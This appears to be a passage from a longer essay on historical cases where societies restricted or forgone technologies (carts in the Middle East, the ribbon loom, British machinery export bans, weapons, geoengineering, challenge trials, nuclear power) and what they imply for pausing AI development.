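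### Camels and carts

The Romans and their predecessors used carts throughout the Middle East and North Africa, but carts largely disappeared from the region between about the third and seventh centuries. A French traveller, the Comte de Volney, reported in the 1780s that he had seen no wagons or carts in Syria.

In *The Camel and the Wheel* (1975), the historian Richard Bulliet argued that carriers switched from carts to camels because camels were cheaper, not because any ruler or religion banned carts. Camels need no paved roads or wooden wagons, they can graze on scrub, and one person can lead several in a line. Arabian breeders also developed a new saddle in the last centuries BC, which helped them fight from camelback and win control of the caravan trade.

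Roman prices support his argument. In 301 the emperor Diocletian set maximum charges for transport throughout the empire. A carrier could charge up to 20 denarii a mile for a 1,200-pound wagonload, but only 8 for a 600-pound camel load. Two camels could therefore carry the same weight for 16 denarii a mile, a fifth less. In terms of the earlier worked example, people gained by switching because the substitute was worth more than the original technology.

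Once carts had gone, towns had less need for wide, straight streets, and builders gradually narrowed them. Bulliet thinks this made it harder for carts to return. Wheeled transport became common again only in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, with European carriages and then motor vehicles, though the dates vary from place to place and carts survived in parts of Anatolia. People throughout the region went on using wheels to grind grain, raise water and shape pots, so the camel replaced the wheel only in transport.

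The wheeled toys of ancient Mesoamerica are not evidence that people there refused to use the wheel either. Without horses or oxen, people would have had to pull any cart themselves, often over steep ground.

The Tokugawa shogunate is a better example of deliberate restriction. It kept carts off most of its main highways but allowed them in some cities. This spared the roads and protected the income of porters and packhorse drivers. People could still move heavy goods by ship.

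### Which restrictions were deliberate, and what ended them

| Case | Was it deliberate? | Effect | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman printing in Arabic script | Disputed | Almost no printing by Muslims until 1729 | Official approval in 1727, then demand for textbooks and other books |
| English printing licences | Yes | Fewer presses and some control of content | Parliament let the law lapse in 1695 |
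| Ming state voyages | Yes | No more expeditions on that scale after 1433 | The Ming never resumed them |
| Ming ban on private trade | Yes | Less legal trade and more smuggling | Piracy and pressure from coastal provinces |
| Tokugawa gun controls | Yes, as regulation | Few new weapons, but guns common in villages | Internal disorder and foreign threats |
| Middle Eastern carts | No | Carts rare for more than a thousand years | Carriages and motor vehicles |

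In the cases where a technology was most completely absent, it is least clear that anyone decided to forgo it. Middle Eastern carriers dropped the cart because they had a cheaper way to move goods, and Ottoman readers may have been content with manuscripts. The governments of Ming China and Tokugawa Japan certainly did impose restrictions, but people there went on building ships and owning guns.

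The Ming trade ban is the best documented attempt to restrict a general-purpose technology for centuries. It lasted almost 200 years, well past the 25-year threshold for a durable slowing, and may well have held back Chinese shipping. But it applied to one country's private merchants, many of whom ignored it, and European shipbuilders were improving their ocean-going ships throughout its last century.

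## Why did bans in one country rarely last?

The Ming trade ban did not apply to shipbuilders in Lisbon. Many historians think Europe overtook China partly because it was politically fragmented, meaning it was divided into states that could not impose laws on one another. No European ruler could ban a technology across the whole continent, and a ruler who banned one at home risked falling behind other states.

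The explanation is that a technology banned in one state will survive in another, and that competition will soon force the state with the ban to lift it. There is much better evidence that the technology survives elsewhere than that competition ends the ban quickly.

### From Hume to Mokyr

The philosopher David Hume made an early version of the argument in 1742. Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, quotes his view that learning does best among "a number of neighboring and independent states, connected together by commerce and policy". Hume thought that neighbours spur each other on, but he put more weight on the limits that small territories place on power. He argued that in China, a single empire with one language and one law, the authority of a teacher such as Confucius spread everywhere and few people dared to question it. In Europe, foreigners could criticise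 Descartes even while the French admired him.

The economic historian Eric Jones applied the idea to growth in *The European Miracle* (1981). Mountains, forests and marshes separated Europe's best farming areas, so no conqueror united them for long. Jones saw the resulting system of states as a kind of insurance, because if one ruler made a disastrous decision, other states carried on and skilled people could move to them.

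Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) made famous the argument that political fragmentation keeps any one ruler from blocking an innovation. Several rulers and nobles refused to give Columbus ships before Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain agreed. Diamond contrasts this with the Ming voyages, which one court could end for all of China. He later argued that a moderate degree of fragmentation is best.

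The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that people seek bans because new techniques make some of them worse off and the market gives them no way to object. A weaver can decline to buy a new loom but cannot stop his neighbour from buying one, so he turns to his guild, the town council or parliament. Owners of machinery seldom resist, because they can buy the new kind, as water-mill owners in Lancashire did when they bought steam engines. Craftsmen have more reason to resist, because a man of 50 cannot replace his skills as easily.

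Mokyr expresses a society's decision as a weighted mixture, which in simplified notation is

G = αM + βD + (1 − α − β)V

M, D and V show whether the market, an authorised body (such as a guild or parliament) and a popular vote would each adopt the technique (1) or refuse it (0). Each one's weight can be read as the probability that it makes the decision. If only the market would adopt a loom, and the market's weight, α, is 0.1, the loom has a 10% chance of adoption. People who expect to lose from new techniques therefore try to reduce α, so that they do not have to fight each invention separately.

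If opponents of innovation succeed, the society stops inventing. The historian Donald Cardwell observed that no society stays technologically creative for long, a pattern now called Cardwell's Law. Mokyr (1994), in *Cardwell Law and the Political-Economy of Technological-Progress*, simulated the struggle between innovators and their opponents. Under fairly general conditions, a single economy eventually stagnated permanently. When several economies competed, the world as a whole avoided this, even though each economy would have stagnated alone. The simulation shows that competition between economies could have kept invention going, but doesn't establish that it did.

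### How competition is supposed to end a ban

The argument has four steps:

1. **Inventors move.** People who cannot use a technique at home take it, or the knowledge of it, to a place where they can.
2. **Rivals adopt.** A neighbouring state lets them work, because it wants the trade or the weapons.
3. **The abstaining state loses trade or wars.** Its producers cannot match the new prices, or its army cannot match the new arms.
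4. **The ban is lifted.** Its supporters lose influence, or the ruler decides that it costs too much.

Tokugawa Japan had restricted guns rather than banned them, but it followed the last two steps when it rushed to buy modern guns after 1853. Mokyr's examples mostly concern trade. In the early nineteenth century, British watchmakers resisted new methods and fell behind foreign competitors, although Britain led in most other industries. In the 1920s and 1930s, Bombay's cotton mills lost much of their market to mills elsewhere. Historians attribute this loss to trade unions' opposition to reorganising the work.

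Any of the steps can fail. A government can use tariffs to shield its producers from cheaper foreign goods. Mokyr considers open trade the best guarantee that an economy will use the best available techniques, but he doesn't consider it necessary, since Britain before the 1840s and the United States in the late nineteenth century were both protectionist and inventive. Rulers may also tolerate the losses, or blame them on something else.

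Borders can even make a technology easier to stop, because one that has to cross them, such as a boat or a railway, needs the consent of every state on the route. In 1707 the inventor Denis Papin tried to take a paddle-wheel boat downriver from Kassel, in Hesse, towards the sea and England. It got only as far as Münden, in the next state, where the local boatmen seized and destroyed it. According to an account reproduced by Today in Science History, they did so because they feared for their livelihoods.

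### The ribbon loom

The ribbon loom let one person weave several ribbons side by side, while an ordinary loom wove one at a time. Ribbon weavers expected it to put them out of work. In a book published in Venice in 1636, Secondo Lancellotti told a story about an early version in Danzig that could weave four to six pieces at once. The town's mayor supposedly feared unemployment so much that he had the inventor secretly strangled or drowned. The story may be a legend, but the later bans are well documented.

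Weavers in Leiden rioted against the loom, and the town council banned it. The Dutch States General restricted it in several decrees in the 1630s, then allowed it under conditions from December 1661. Cologne banned it in 1676. An imperial edict of February 1685 extended the ban to all of Germany, and Hamburg's senate had a loom burnt in public. Emperor Charles VI renewed the edict in 1719, which suggests that people were ignoring it. Saxony did not openly permit the loom until 1765.

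Basel was free to decide for itself, because Switzerland had left the Holy Roman Empire in 1648. Refugees from France and the Netherlands had started the city's silk-ribbon industry early in the seventeenth century. The Basel Historical Museum dates the industry's breakthrough to about 1670, when local weavers reconstructed a loom from Haarlem and gained an advantage over their French competitors. Families in the surrounding countryside wove ribbons on these looms at home. Making and selling dyes for the silk later helped Basel develop a chemical industry.

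The first two steps happened almost exactly as the theory predicts. Skilled people brought the trade to Basel, and Basel adopted the ribbon loom while its neighbours were banning it. But the Dutch restrictions lasted about 30 years, and Saxony waited 80 years after the imperial edict before allowing the loom. Both periods are longer than the 25 years that count as a durable slowing. Fragmentation ensured that the loom survived, but it did not end the bans quickly.

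Guilds sometimes obstructed the loom, but they could also help it spread, even when many of their members disliked it. In a chapter of *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800* (Epstein and Prak, 2008), the historian Ulrich Pfister observes that guilds trained the skilled workers on whom the loom's spread depended.

### Britain's ban on exporting machinery

Britain wanted to keep its machinery to itself, not to give it up. Barnett and colleagues date the export ban to the early nineteenth century, but it began much earlier:

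- In 1696 Parliament prohibited the export of the stocking frame, a knitting machine.
- In 1719 it made recruiting skilled workers for foreign employers a crime. Workers who ignored an official warning to come home could lose their right to inherit property in Britain.
- In 1750 it restricted exports of tools for making silk and woollen cloth, and in 1774 it added tools for cotton and linen.
- In 1781 it extended the ban on textile machinery to models and plans.
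- In 1824 it let skilled workers emigrate freely, and from 1825 the government licensed some exports of machinery.
- In 1843 it repealed the remaining restrictions.

Britain failed to keep its textile machinery from spreading abroad. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning frame in 1769. By 1784 Johann Gottfried Brügelmann was running a copy near Düsseldorf, in a mill he named Cromford after Arkwright's own. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to New York in 1789 without revealing his trade. He rebuilt the machines largely from memory and had them spinning in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. In the late 1790s Lieven Bauwens, a businessman from Ghent, smuggled out skilled workers and parts of the spinning mule, a later machine. British officials seized some of his shipments, but he got enough through to open mills in Paris and Ghent.

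Smugglers could also take machines apart and hide the forbidden pieces among goods that were legal to export. When a parliamentary committee investigated in 1841, British machine makers were complaining that the law gave their business to Belgian and French competitors. American software companies made much the same complaint about export controls on encryption 150 years later.

These dates imply that foreigners took 15 to 21 years to copy Arkwright's frame, but the ban may explain only part of the delay. Foreign mills also needed mechanics who could maintain the machines and enough customers to justify buying them. The ban on cotton machinery remained law for 69 years, long after it had stopped keeping the main inventions in Britain.

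Formal duration is therefore a poor measure of a ban's effect, and comparing the durations of past bans can also mislead. In *The Futility of Prohibition*, Kelly plots the length of past bans against their starting dates and finds that later bans were shorter, but he included only bans that had already ended. On a chart drawn in 2010, a ban that began in 1990 could appear only if it had lasted 20 years or less, while a ban from 1500 could have lasted for centuries. The chart would slope downwards even if bans were not getting shorter.

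### The arithmetic of independent decisions

Suppose ten states have banned a technology, and each has a 0.9 chance of keeping its ban over some period. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. For 50 states the chance is about 0.005, so a worldwide ban looks very unlikely to last, even though each state is quite likely to keep its own.

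The result depends on the states deciding independently. If they all follow one decision, perhaps by copying the same leader, the chance is 0.9 no matter how many states there are. Real cases presumably lie between these two. The middle column of the table assumes an even chance that all the states follow one decision and an even chance that each decides for itself.

| Number of states | All decide independently | Even chance of a shared decision | All follow one decision |
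|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

With 50 states, even partial correlation makes it about ninety times as likely that all of them keep a ban. States may also be more willing to keep a ban while others are keeping theirs. If one state has a 0.9 chance of keeping its ban, and each additional state has a 0.99 chance if all the earlier ones have kept theirs, the chance that all 50 do so is 0.55.

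Correlation between states' decisions can also work against a ban. If one state's departure frightens the others into leaving, the restriction ends everywhere. The calculation gives every state equal weight, even though many could not build the technology. A small state lifting its ban matters little if it has no engineers, money or equipment.

### Did fragmentation speed up invention?

It is hard to test whether fragmentation made Europe more inventive, because Europe and China differed in so many ways. In 2023, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and three colleagues tested the geographical part of Diamond's argument by simulating how states would expand across a map of real terrain and farmland. In the simulations, China tended to unite while Europe stayed divided. This supports Diamond's explanation of why Europe was fragmented, but not the claim that fragmentation made it inventive.

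In 2020, Klaus Desmet, Avner Greif and Stephen Parente argued that craftsmen stopped resisting machines once nearby towns competed closely enough to take their customers. Their model, fitted to historical data on this competition, reproduced the timing of industrialisation in both England and China. But England's towns shared a king and parliament, so the competition that mattered there was between towns rather than sovereign states.

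Yasheng Huang counted inventions in *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023), using a database drawn largely from Joseph Needham's history of Chinese science. He found that China produced the most inventions per person between the fall of the Han dynasty in 220 and the Sui reunification in the 580s, when several states were usually competing. The finding fits the theory well, but it depends on which early inventions later writers happened to record and on very uncertain population figures.

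Song China (960–1279) is the hardest case for the theory to explain. Inventors developed movable type and new gunpowder weapons, and sailors began to navigate by compass, under a single dynasty that came to rule around 100 million people. Defenders of the theory reply that the Song faced powerful neighbours, including the Liao and Jin states, and could not safely neglect their army. Cardwell's Law also allows a single state to have a creative period, as long as it eventually ends. These replies are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test, because nearly all states in history would count as fragmented if a unified state with strong neighbours does.

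Fragmentation also caused enormous damage. The sociologist Charles Tilly found that at least one war involving a great power was being fought in more than 90% of the years between 1500 and 1700. The Thirty Years' War killed perhaps a fifth or more of the people in the German lands. Small states charged tolls on each other's goods, which shrank markets and left inventors fewer customers. India was also divided for much of its history but did not industrialise early, so competition between states was not enough by itself.

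We therefore don't know whether fragmentation made Europe more inventive overall. But to explain why local bans did not remove technologies from the world, it is enough that a state outside a ban can keep the technology alive, as Basel did.

### Restrictions that spread without a treaty

Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied resisted technologies for the group AI Impacts, argued in 2023 that bans can work without a world authority. In his view, restrictions in a few important places can hold back a whole field, and researchers do not simply move elsewhere.

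Heninger argues that preventing innovation is easier than preventing the spread of an existing technology, because innovation is concentrated in a few cities. A centre of research needs educated people, capital, reliable laws and the prospect of profit, which are hard to reproduce in another country. Countries that ignore international norms often lack them. Copying is much easier than inventing, because the copier knows that the technology works and can often obtain the design. Britain's machinery ban was hard to enforce because it tried to stop the spread of machines that were already running, which smugglers could copy.

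Nuclear power is one of Heninger's main examples. American rules applied only in the United States, but he thinks they slowed research worldwide. A reactor that began producing power in China in 2021 is based on a German reactor that ran from 1967 to 1988. He also points to human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Many countries made these trials very difficult without any treaty requiring it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Russia and China relaxed some of their rules on vaccines and approved vaccines sooner than Western countries. But Heninger says the resulting vaccines were less effective because the best medical research had remained in the West.

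Governments can arrive at similar rules without needing each other's agreement, because they respond to the same events. After the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, the United States tightened its drug laws in 1962 and Britain set up a committee to review the safety of new drugs in 1963. Regulators also copy one another, and scientists in different countries often share ethical standards. These influences move states from the left-hand column of the table towards the right.

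Several objections weaken Heninger's case:

- **He selected restrictions that worked.** His list says little about how often they fail. One reader pointed out that it left out failures, and suggested that those mostly involved things people could make cheaply and secretly.
- **A common cause may explain the pattern.** If nuclear plants were too expensive everywhere, companies in many countries would have stopped building them whatever American regulators did.
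- **The restrictions were incomplete.** British researchers infected volunteers with the Covid-19 virus in 2021, although vaccines were by then already in use. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and then continued to develop them, as Heninger acknowledges.
- **AI may be different.** Researchers can work on it remotely and copy finished software at almost no cost, and companies may earn back their money much faster than the builders of a nuclear plant. Heninger lists several of these differences himself but thinks that none makes regulation impossible.

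Because of the selection problem, we can't use his examples to estimate how likely the next restriction is to work, but they do show that independence is a poor assumption. Most of his evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, which would count as durable slowing but not as forgoing a technology for good. By his account, even Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, thought existing institutions might be able to pause AI research for 50 years, though not for 1,000.

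### Fewer suppliers, but still rivals

A ribbon loom needed wood and a good carpenter, but the most advanced AI needs chips that come mostly from TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Many countries would therefore struggle to provide the chips for researchers who moved there to escape a ban. Chatham House notes that developing countries mostly lack advanced AI of their own and depend on the United States or China for it. An agreement between a few governments could bind almost everyone able to build advanced AI.

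Those governments are still competing with each other. The R Street Institute (2023), an American think tank that favours free markets, calls proposals for AI bans and pauses futile because many nations would never give up the technology while their adversaries were advancing. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) claim that China favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat, while American law makes the United States keep its commitments. They compare this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles. Their claim is a prediction about Chinese intentions, not evidence that China has broken an AI agreement, but if an American government believed it, that government would be less willing to sign one.

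Control over chips can also make cooperation harder. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that American efforts to slow Chinese AI companies could disrupt progress towards a global framework for AI safety. If those efforts push China into making its own advanced chips, an agreement would also have to cover more suppliers.

Even a ban that only a few states need to keep can become unlikely to last as the decades pass. Suppose only two states could build a technology, and each had a 0.9 chance of keeping a ban through any given decade. If their decisions were independent of each other and from decade to decade, the chance that both kept it for 50 years would be 0.35, the same as for ten states over one decade. If mutual suspicion reduced each state's chance to 0.7 a decade, the chance that both kept it for 50 years would fall below 0.03. Inspections could raise that chance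 by giving each state a reason to keep the ban for as long as the other did.

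## What kinds of technology have been forgone?

Heninger's examples come from one of four surveys of technologies that people have turned down or held back. Kelly found about 40 cases, Matthijs Maas has a longlist of about 160, Katja Grace lists around ten groups of technologies, and Heninger's organisation, AI Impacts, has studied three cases in depth. The surveys counted different things, so their totals are not estimates of the same quantity.

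### What each survey counts

In *The Futility of Prohibition*, Kelly counts official bans on specific technologies by nations, religious groups or whole cultures. This excludes technologies that people held back without a ban, for example by refusing to fund research. His examples include crossbows, bathtubs, blood transfusions and television. Because he finds so few bans in a thousand years, Kelly concludes that it is hard to say no to a technology and that a ban can only postpone one. But bans would also be rare if people had seldom wanted them, and his chart leaves out bans still in force, so it could not have included one that succeeded permanently.

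Maas includes delays, refusals and technologies that people abandoned after developing them. He calls his 160 entries candidates because many need further analysis. He rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how well it would transfer to advanced AI, but describes the ratings as subjective. In some of the examples in his Verfassungsblog essay, nobody decided to refuse the technology. English inventors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In his account, electric cars lost their early share of the American market because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. Electric cars' short range is at least as good an explanation, and would make this a case of displacement. Maas concludes that states have shown more restraint than their interests would predict. His list can't show how much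 more, because it mixes refusals with oversights and commercial failures.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists technologies that she guesses are valuable and that people have pursued far more slowly than they could have, out of concern for safety or ethics. The list includes fracking and recreational drugs, and she adds that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons may not be useful. One of the few figures she gives concerns vaccines against strep A bacteria. American regulators banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection was killing 500,000 people a year. The ban could count as a durable slowing, but nobody knows whether a vaccine would have worked, so the number of deaths does not show how much harm the ban did.

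Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that economic forces are weaker than most people think. Her example of penicillin supports only the second point. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to develop a drug from the mould until 1939, although nobody was trying to prevent it.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has the narrowest definition. Somebody must have had reason to expect a large gain from a technology and held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others. The researchers found cases by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then picked the promising ones, which caused the selection problem in Heninger's examples. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the three finished studies, on geoengineering, vaccine challenge trials and nuclear power,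 and about a dozen plausible cases that the group has not investigated, including airships and the gases that damage the ozone layer.

### Weapons that states dropped

Weapons appear in all four surveys. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed past attempts at arms control and argue that success depends on desirability and feasibility. A limit is desirable if a weapon's military value is low compared with how horrible people find it, and feasible if social and political conditions let states agree on it and keep to it. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the American think tank CNAS, treats nuclear and chemical weapons as the best illustration of desirability. Nuclear weapons are far more destructive than chemical ones, but the states that have them think nothing else would protect them as well. Poison gas drifts with the wind and soldiers can wear masks, so most armies had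 less to lose from the 1993 treaty that banned it, though Syria used gas even after joining.

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 because germs act slowly and unpredictably in battle, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Officials also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. A treaty banning biological weapons followed in 1972, but it did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet leaders evidently thought these weapons useful enough to break a treaty for.

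Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all worked on them and gave them up. The material was awkward to handle and decayed in storage, and nuclear weapons did far more damage. The two superpowers proposed a treaty against radiological weapons in 1979, but negotiators never finished it, so no treaty banned them. Iraq tested a radiological bomb in 1987 and then gave up the idea too.

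From 1967 to 1972, the United States seeded clouds over supply routes in Southeast Asia to lengthen the monsoon and wash out the roads. The flights stopped five years before governments signed the Environmental Modification Convention, so press exposure and doubtful results are likelier reasons than treaties, which Maas credits with ending weather control programmes of this kind. The convention forbids only hostile uses with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, and nobody has publicly proved a violation. Many governments still seed clouds to bring rain.

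Maas also reports that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they started or considered. Their reasons varied:

- Sweden stopped in the 1960s, partly because of the cost and partly because it expected American help in a war.
- South Korea and Taiwan gave in to American pressure.
- South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as the threats on its borders receded and apartheid was ending.
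- Iraq lost its programme to war and international inspectors after 1991, so "abandoned" is a generous word for it.

Iraq, Libya and North Korea all sought nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea succeeded. National decisions to forgo the weapons resemble local bans, since nine countries have them today. But these decisions show that governments sometimes turn down a very powerful technology, especially if an ally's weapons can substitute for their own.

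### Geoengineering

Geoengineering is the deliberate, large-scale alteration of the planet's environment to counteract global warming. In the version researchers discuss most, aircraft would spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would directly cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring worldwide benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Side effects, such as reduced solar power output, might cost another $100 billion a year. A large country acting alone would gain only on the order of $10 billion a year after costs.

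The benefits are less certain than these figures suggest. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* describes simulations in which the particles offset the projected warming but had extreme effects on rainfall and temperature in some regions. A working paper from the UN Environment Programme finds that the technique is not a viable response to climate change. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement welcomes that finding in *Precaution Means Non-Use* and reports that more than 600 academics want governments to agree not to use the technique.

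Opponents held the technique back mainly by discouraging research. According to AI Impacts, a taboo limited publications to one or two papers a year until 2006, when the Nobel-winning chemist Paul Crutzen broke it. By 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 a year. Outdoor experiments remained difficult. Harvard researchers began planning a small release of chalk particles from a balloon in 2015, but Indigenous and environmental groups opposed a test flight over Sweden, and the project ended in 2024. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that opponents object to experiments because nobody has shown the technique to be safe, which nobody can do without experiments.

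This restraint is now weakening. Poulin reports that Make Sunsets, an American company that sells "cooling credits", was still launching balloons of sulphur dioxide in February 2026. By 2025 it had released only about a tenth of a ton, whereas noticeable global cooling would take millions of tons a year. Another company, Stardust Solutions, announced in October 2025 that it had raised $60 million. The British government opposes using the technique, but its research agency is paying for five small outdoor experiments, according to POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing for Parliament. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) sees a growing pursuit of geoengineering by governments and companies for strategic advantage.

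Opponents have also become more active. The countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity have adopted what amounts to a moratorium on outdoor activities, and the European Parliament wants an EU-wide moratorium on use, according to its research service (EPRS, 2026). The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026), which published Poulin's survey, reports that many American state legislatures have considered bans or strict limits.

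Scientists first proposed the technique in 1974, so opposition to research has lasted long enough to count as a durable slowing. It is less clear that anyone has forgone geoengineering itself. The particles would cool the planet within months or years, and the worst harms of warming are decades away, so a government can decline to use them now, lose little, and still use them later.

### Vaccine challenge trials

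In an ordinary final-stage vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. Challenge trials, which infect volunteers deliberately, need far fewer people and can finish within two months, while the ordinary trials of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines against Covid-19 took four. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates what this difference cost:

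1. The pandemic cost the United States $10 trillion to $22 trillion over 25 months, including 1.1 to 1.4 million deaths.
2. If the losses were spread evenly, ending it two months earlier would have saved $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and roughly 90,000 to 110,000 lives.
3. A riskier plan might have saved six months, by exposing volunteers directly to sick people in March 2020. The savings would then have been three times as large.
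4. A second method, which compares American deaths before and after vaccines arrived, gives only 20,000 lives for two months and 60,000 for six.
5. To get worldwide figures, AI Impacts multiplies the money by four and the deaths by six.

The result is about $3 trillion to $21 trillion and 120,000 to 2 million lives, which AI Impacts rounds to 10¹² to 10¹³ dollars and 10⁵ to 10⁶ lives.

The two-month estimate assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020. But AI Impacts says that preparation, which includes growing the virus to medical standards and finding a safe dose, takes at least eight months. Researchers would have had to start by November 2019, before anyone had identified the virus. The six-month estimate avoids this problem only by skipping the preparation, and AI Impacts calls it very speculative.

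*Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) gives a different account of why the main vaccine developers did not use challenge trials. The American government spent more than $18 billion on testing and manufacturing, so companies could pick vaccines and start production without early results from a challenge trial. The virus was also spreading so widely by autumn 2020 that ordinary trials produced results quickly. Rosenheck concludes that an ordinary trial could start and finish sooner than a challenge trial and would provide better evidence of safety.

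AI Impacts puts more weight on ethics boards, which must approve research on people. A board faces a scandal if it approves a harmful study but gets little credit for approving a useful one, which probably makes boards cautious. Researchers still carried out at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, and AI Impacts accepts that the method has been slowed rather than fully resisted. For Covid-19, the existence of a fast substitute seems to explain more than the boards' caution.

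### Were these technologies just not very useful?

Low usefulness would be a simple explanation for all these cases. The table compares the cases on usefulness and other features that might have made restraint easier. The entries are rough judgements.

| Technology | Number of uses | Substitutes | Profit from intermediate versions | Public aversion | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | One | Nuclear and conventional weapons | None | Strong | Low; the laboratories resemble medical ones |
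| Radiological weapons | One | Nuclear weapons, which work better | None | Strong, but early work was secret | Moderate |
| Weather modification in war | One | Bombing | Some, from civilian cloud seeding | Strong once exposed | Low; rain also falls naturally |
| A national nuclear arsenal | One | An ally's protection, for some states | Little | Varied by country | Moderate; high for explosive tests |
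| Stratospheric geoengineering | One | Cutting emissions, at greater cost | Little, from cooling credits | Strong among many scientists and activists | High at full scale, low for small releases |
| Vaccine challenge trials | A few, all medical | Ordinary trials | Possibly large, from earlier vaccine sales | Mixed; 38,000 people offered to take part | High, if a company wants approval |

None of these technologies is general-purpose, and few offered much profit before they were complete. Ease of detection varies too much among them to explain why they were forgone.

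Low usefulness almost completely explains why radiological weapons were forgone, and explains weather modification fairly well. It explains less about biological weapons, given the Soviet programme, and very little about nuclear weapons. The case for challenge trials depended on how much better they were than the alternative. They may have been enormously valuable (v in the earlier formula), but the alternative was almost as valuable (s).

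Geoengineering is harder to dismiss as an example, because weak incentives don't explain why governments did so little research. Much of the estimated benefit would go to people outside the country that paid for it, which gives any one government less reason to pursue it. AI Impacts considers doubt about who could capture the value the main weakness of all three of its cases. But POST puts worldwide spending at about $340 million from 2007 to 2025, or $18 million a year. If a large country thought there was even a 1% chance of eventually gaining $10 billion a year, the expected gain would be $100 million a year, more than five times worldwide spending. The gain would come late, which lowers its present value, but opposition from scientists and campaigners still seems to have held back research.

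That opposition worked while the field was small. A few respected scientists could make a topic disreputable, and campaigners had only one or two experiments to stop.

### Maas on AI

Maas identifies three features that helped states or organisations hold back from a technology on their own: it took a long time to build, with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable along the way; a single institution controlled the work; and the public disliked the technology. American work on nuclear-powered aircraft, one of his examples, had the first two. The government spent about 15 years and $1 billion without getting a usable aircraft, and could end the programme by itself in 1961.

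He thinks AI lacks these features or has them in weaker form, and that it also lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible. Developers can sell each version of an AI system while they work on the next, and several companies compete to build the best system. Public aversion may have changed most since his essay appeared in August 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

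The other sources mostly support him. CNAS expects AI to be hard to control because, like electricity, it has many civilian uses. AI Impacts observes that many people have already invested their careers in the field, so a taboo like the one on geoengineering papers would be harder to establish. It may also be hard to tell a data centre training a powerful model from one updating a search engine.

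Maas still thinks governments could make restraint more likely, for example by steering investment towards different kinds of computer hardware. He presents this as a backup strategy and does not claim that past cases show how to carry it out.

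## Were nuclear power and genetic engineering general-purpose technologies that were held back?

Nuclear power is the third technology that AI Impacts has studied in depth. It is a better test of the historical claim than geoengineering or vaccine trials, because at least one economist has called it a general-purpose technology and several countries have refused it for decades. Genetic engineering fits that term better than nuclear power does. Biologists suspended some of their own experiments with it in 1974, and most European countries have kept genetically modified crops out of their fields since the late 1990s.

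### How they score on the six characteristics

Ruttan (2006), in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, counts nuclear power among six general-purpose technologies that American military spending helped create, along with aircraft, computers, semiconductors, the internet and the space industries. He chose them for their effects on products and productivity in many industries, which is a looser test than the six characteristics. His earlier list, in *The Role of the Public Sector in Technology Development* (Ruttan, 2001), included biotechnology, and it had the whole electric power industry in place of nuclear power.

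| Characteristic | Nuclear power | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting technologies | Yes: uranium enrichment, fuel and waste handling | Yes: enzymes that cut and join DNA, DNA sequencing |
| Inventions it makes possible | Few, such as submarines that stay underwater for months | Many, including new drugs, vaccines and crops |
| Wider social and political change | Mostly through nuclear weapons | Some, in medicine and farming |
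| No close substitutes | Fails for electricity, passes for submarines | Varies by product |
| Use across the economy | Only through electricity | Medicine, farming and some manufacturing |
| Crude start, long improvement | Improvement stalled early in many countries | Yes |

Nuclear power is best described as a candidate general-purpose technology. It reaches most of the economy only through electricity, which coal can also supply. If that were enough to qualify, coal would be a general-purpose technology too. In the 1950s, however, people expected reactors to do much more than generate electricity. The American government built a nuclear-powered merchant ship and tested nuclear explosions for digging canals and harbours, and Ford exhibited a model of a nuclear car. Of the uses outside power stations, only naval propulsion became important.

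Genetic engineering fits the definition of a general-purpose technology better than nuclear power does, although banks and haulage companies have little use for it. Bekar and colleagues think biotechnology qualified once biologists could cut DNA at chosen points, sort the fragments and join them together. Joining fragments from different sources produces recombinant DNA. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, showed how to insert a foreign gene into a cell so that it stayed there. The method was patented in 1980.

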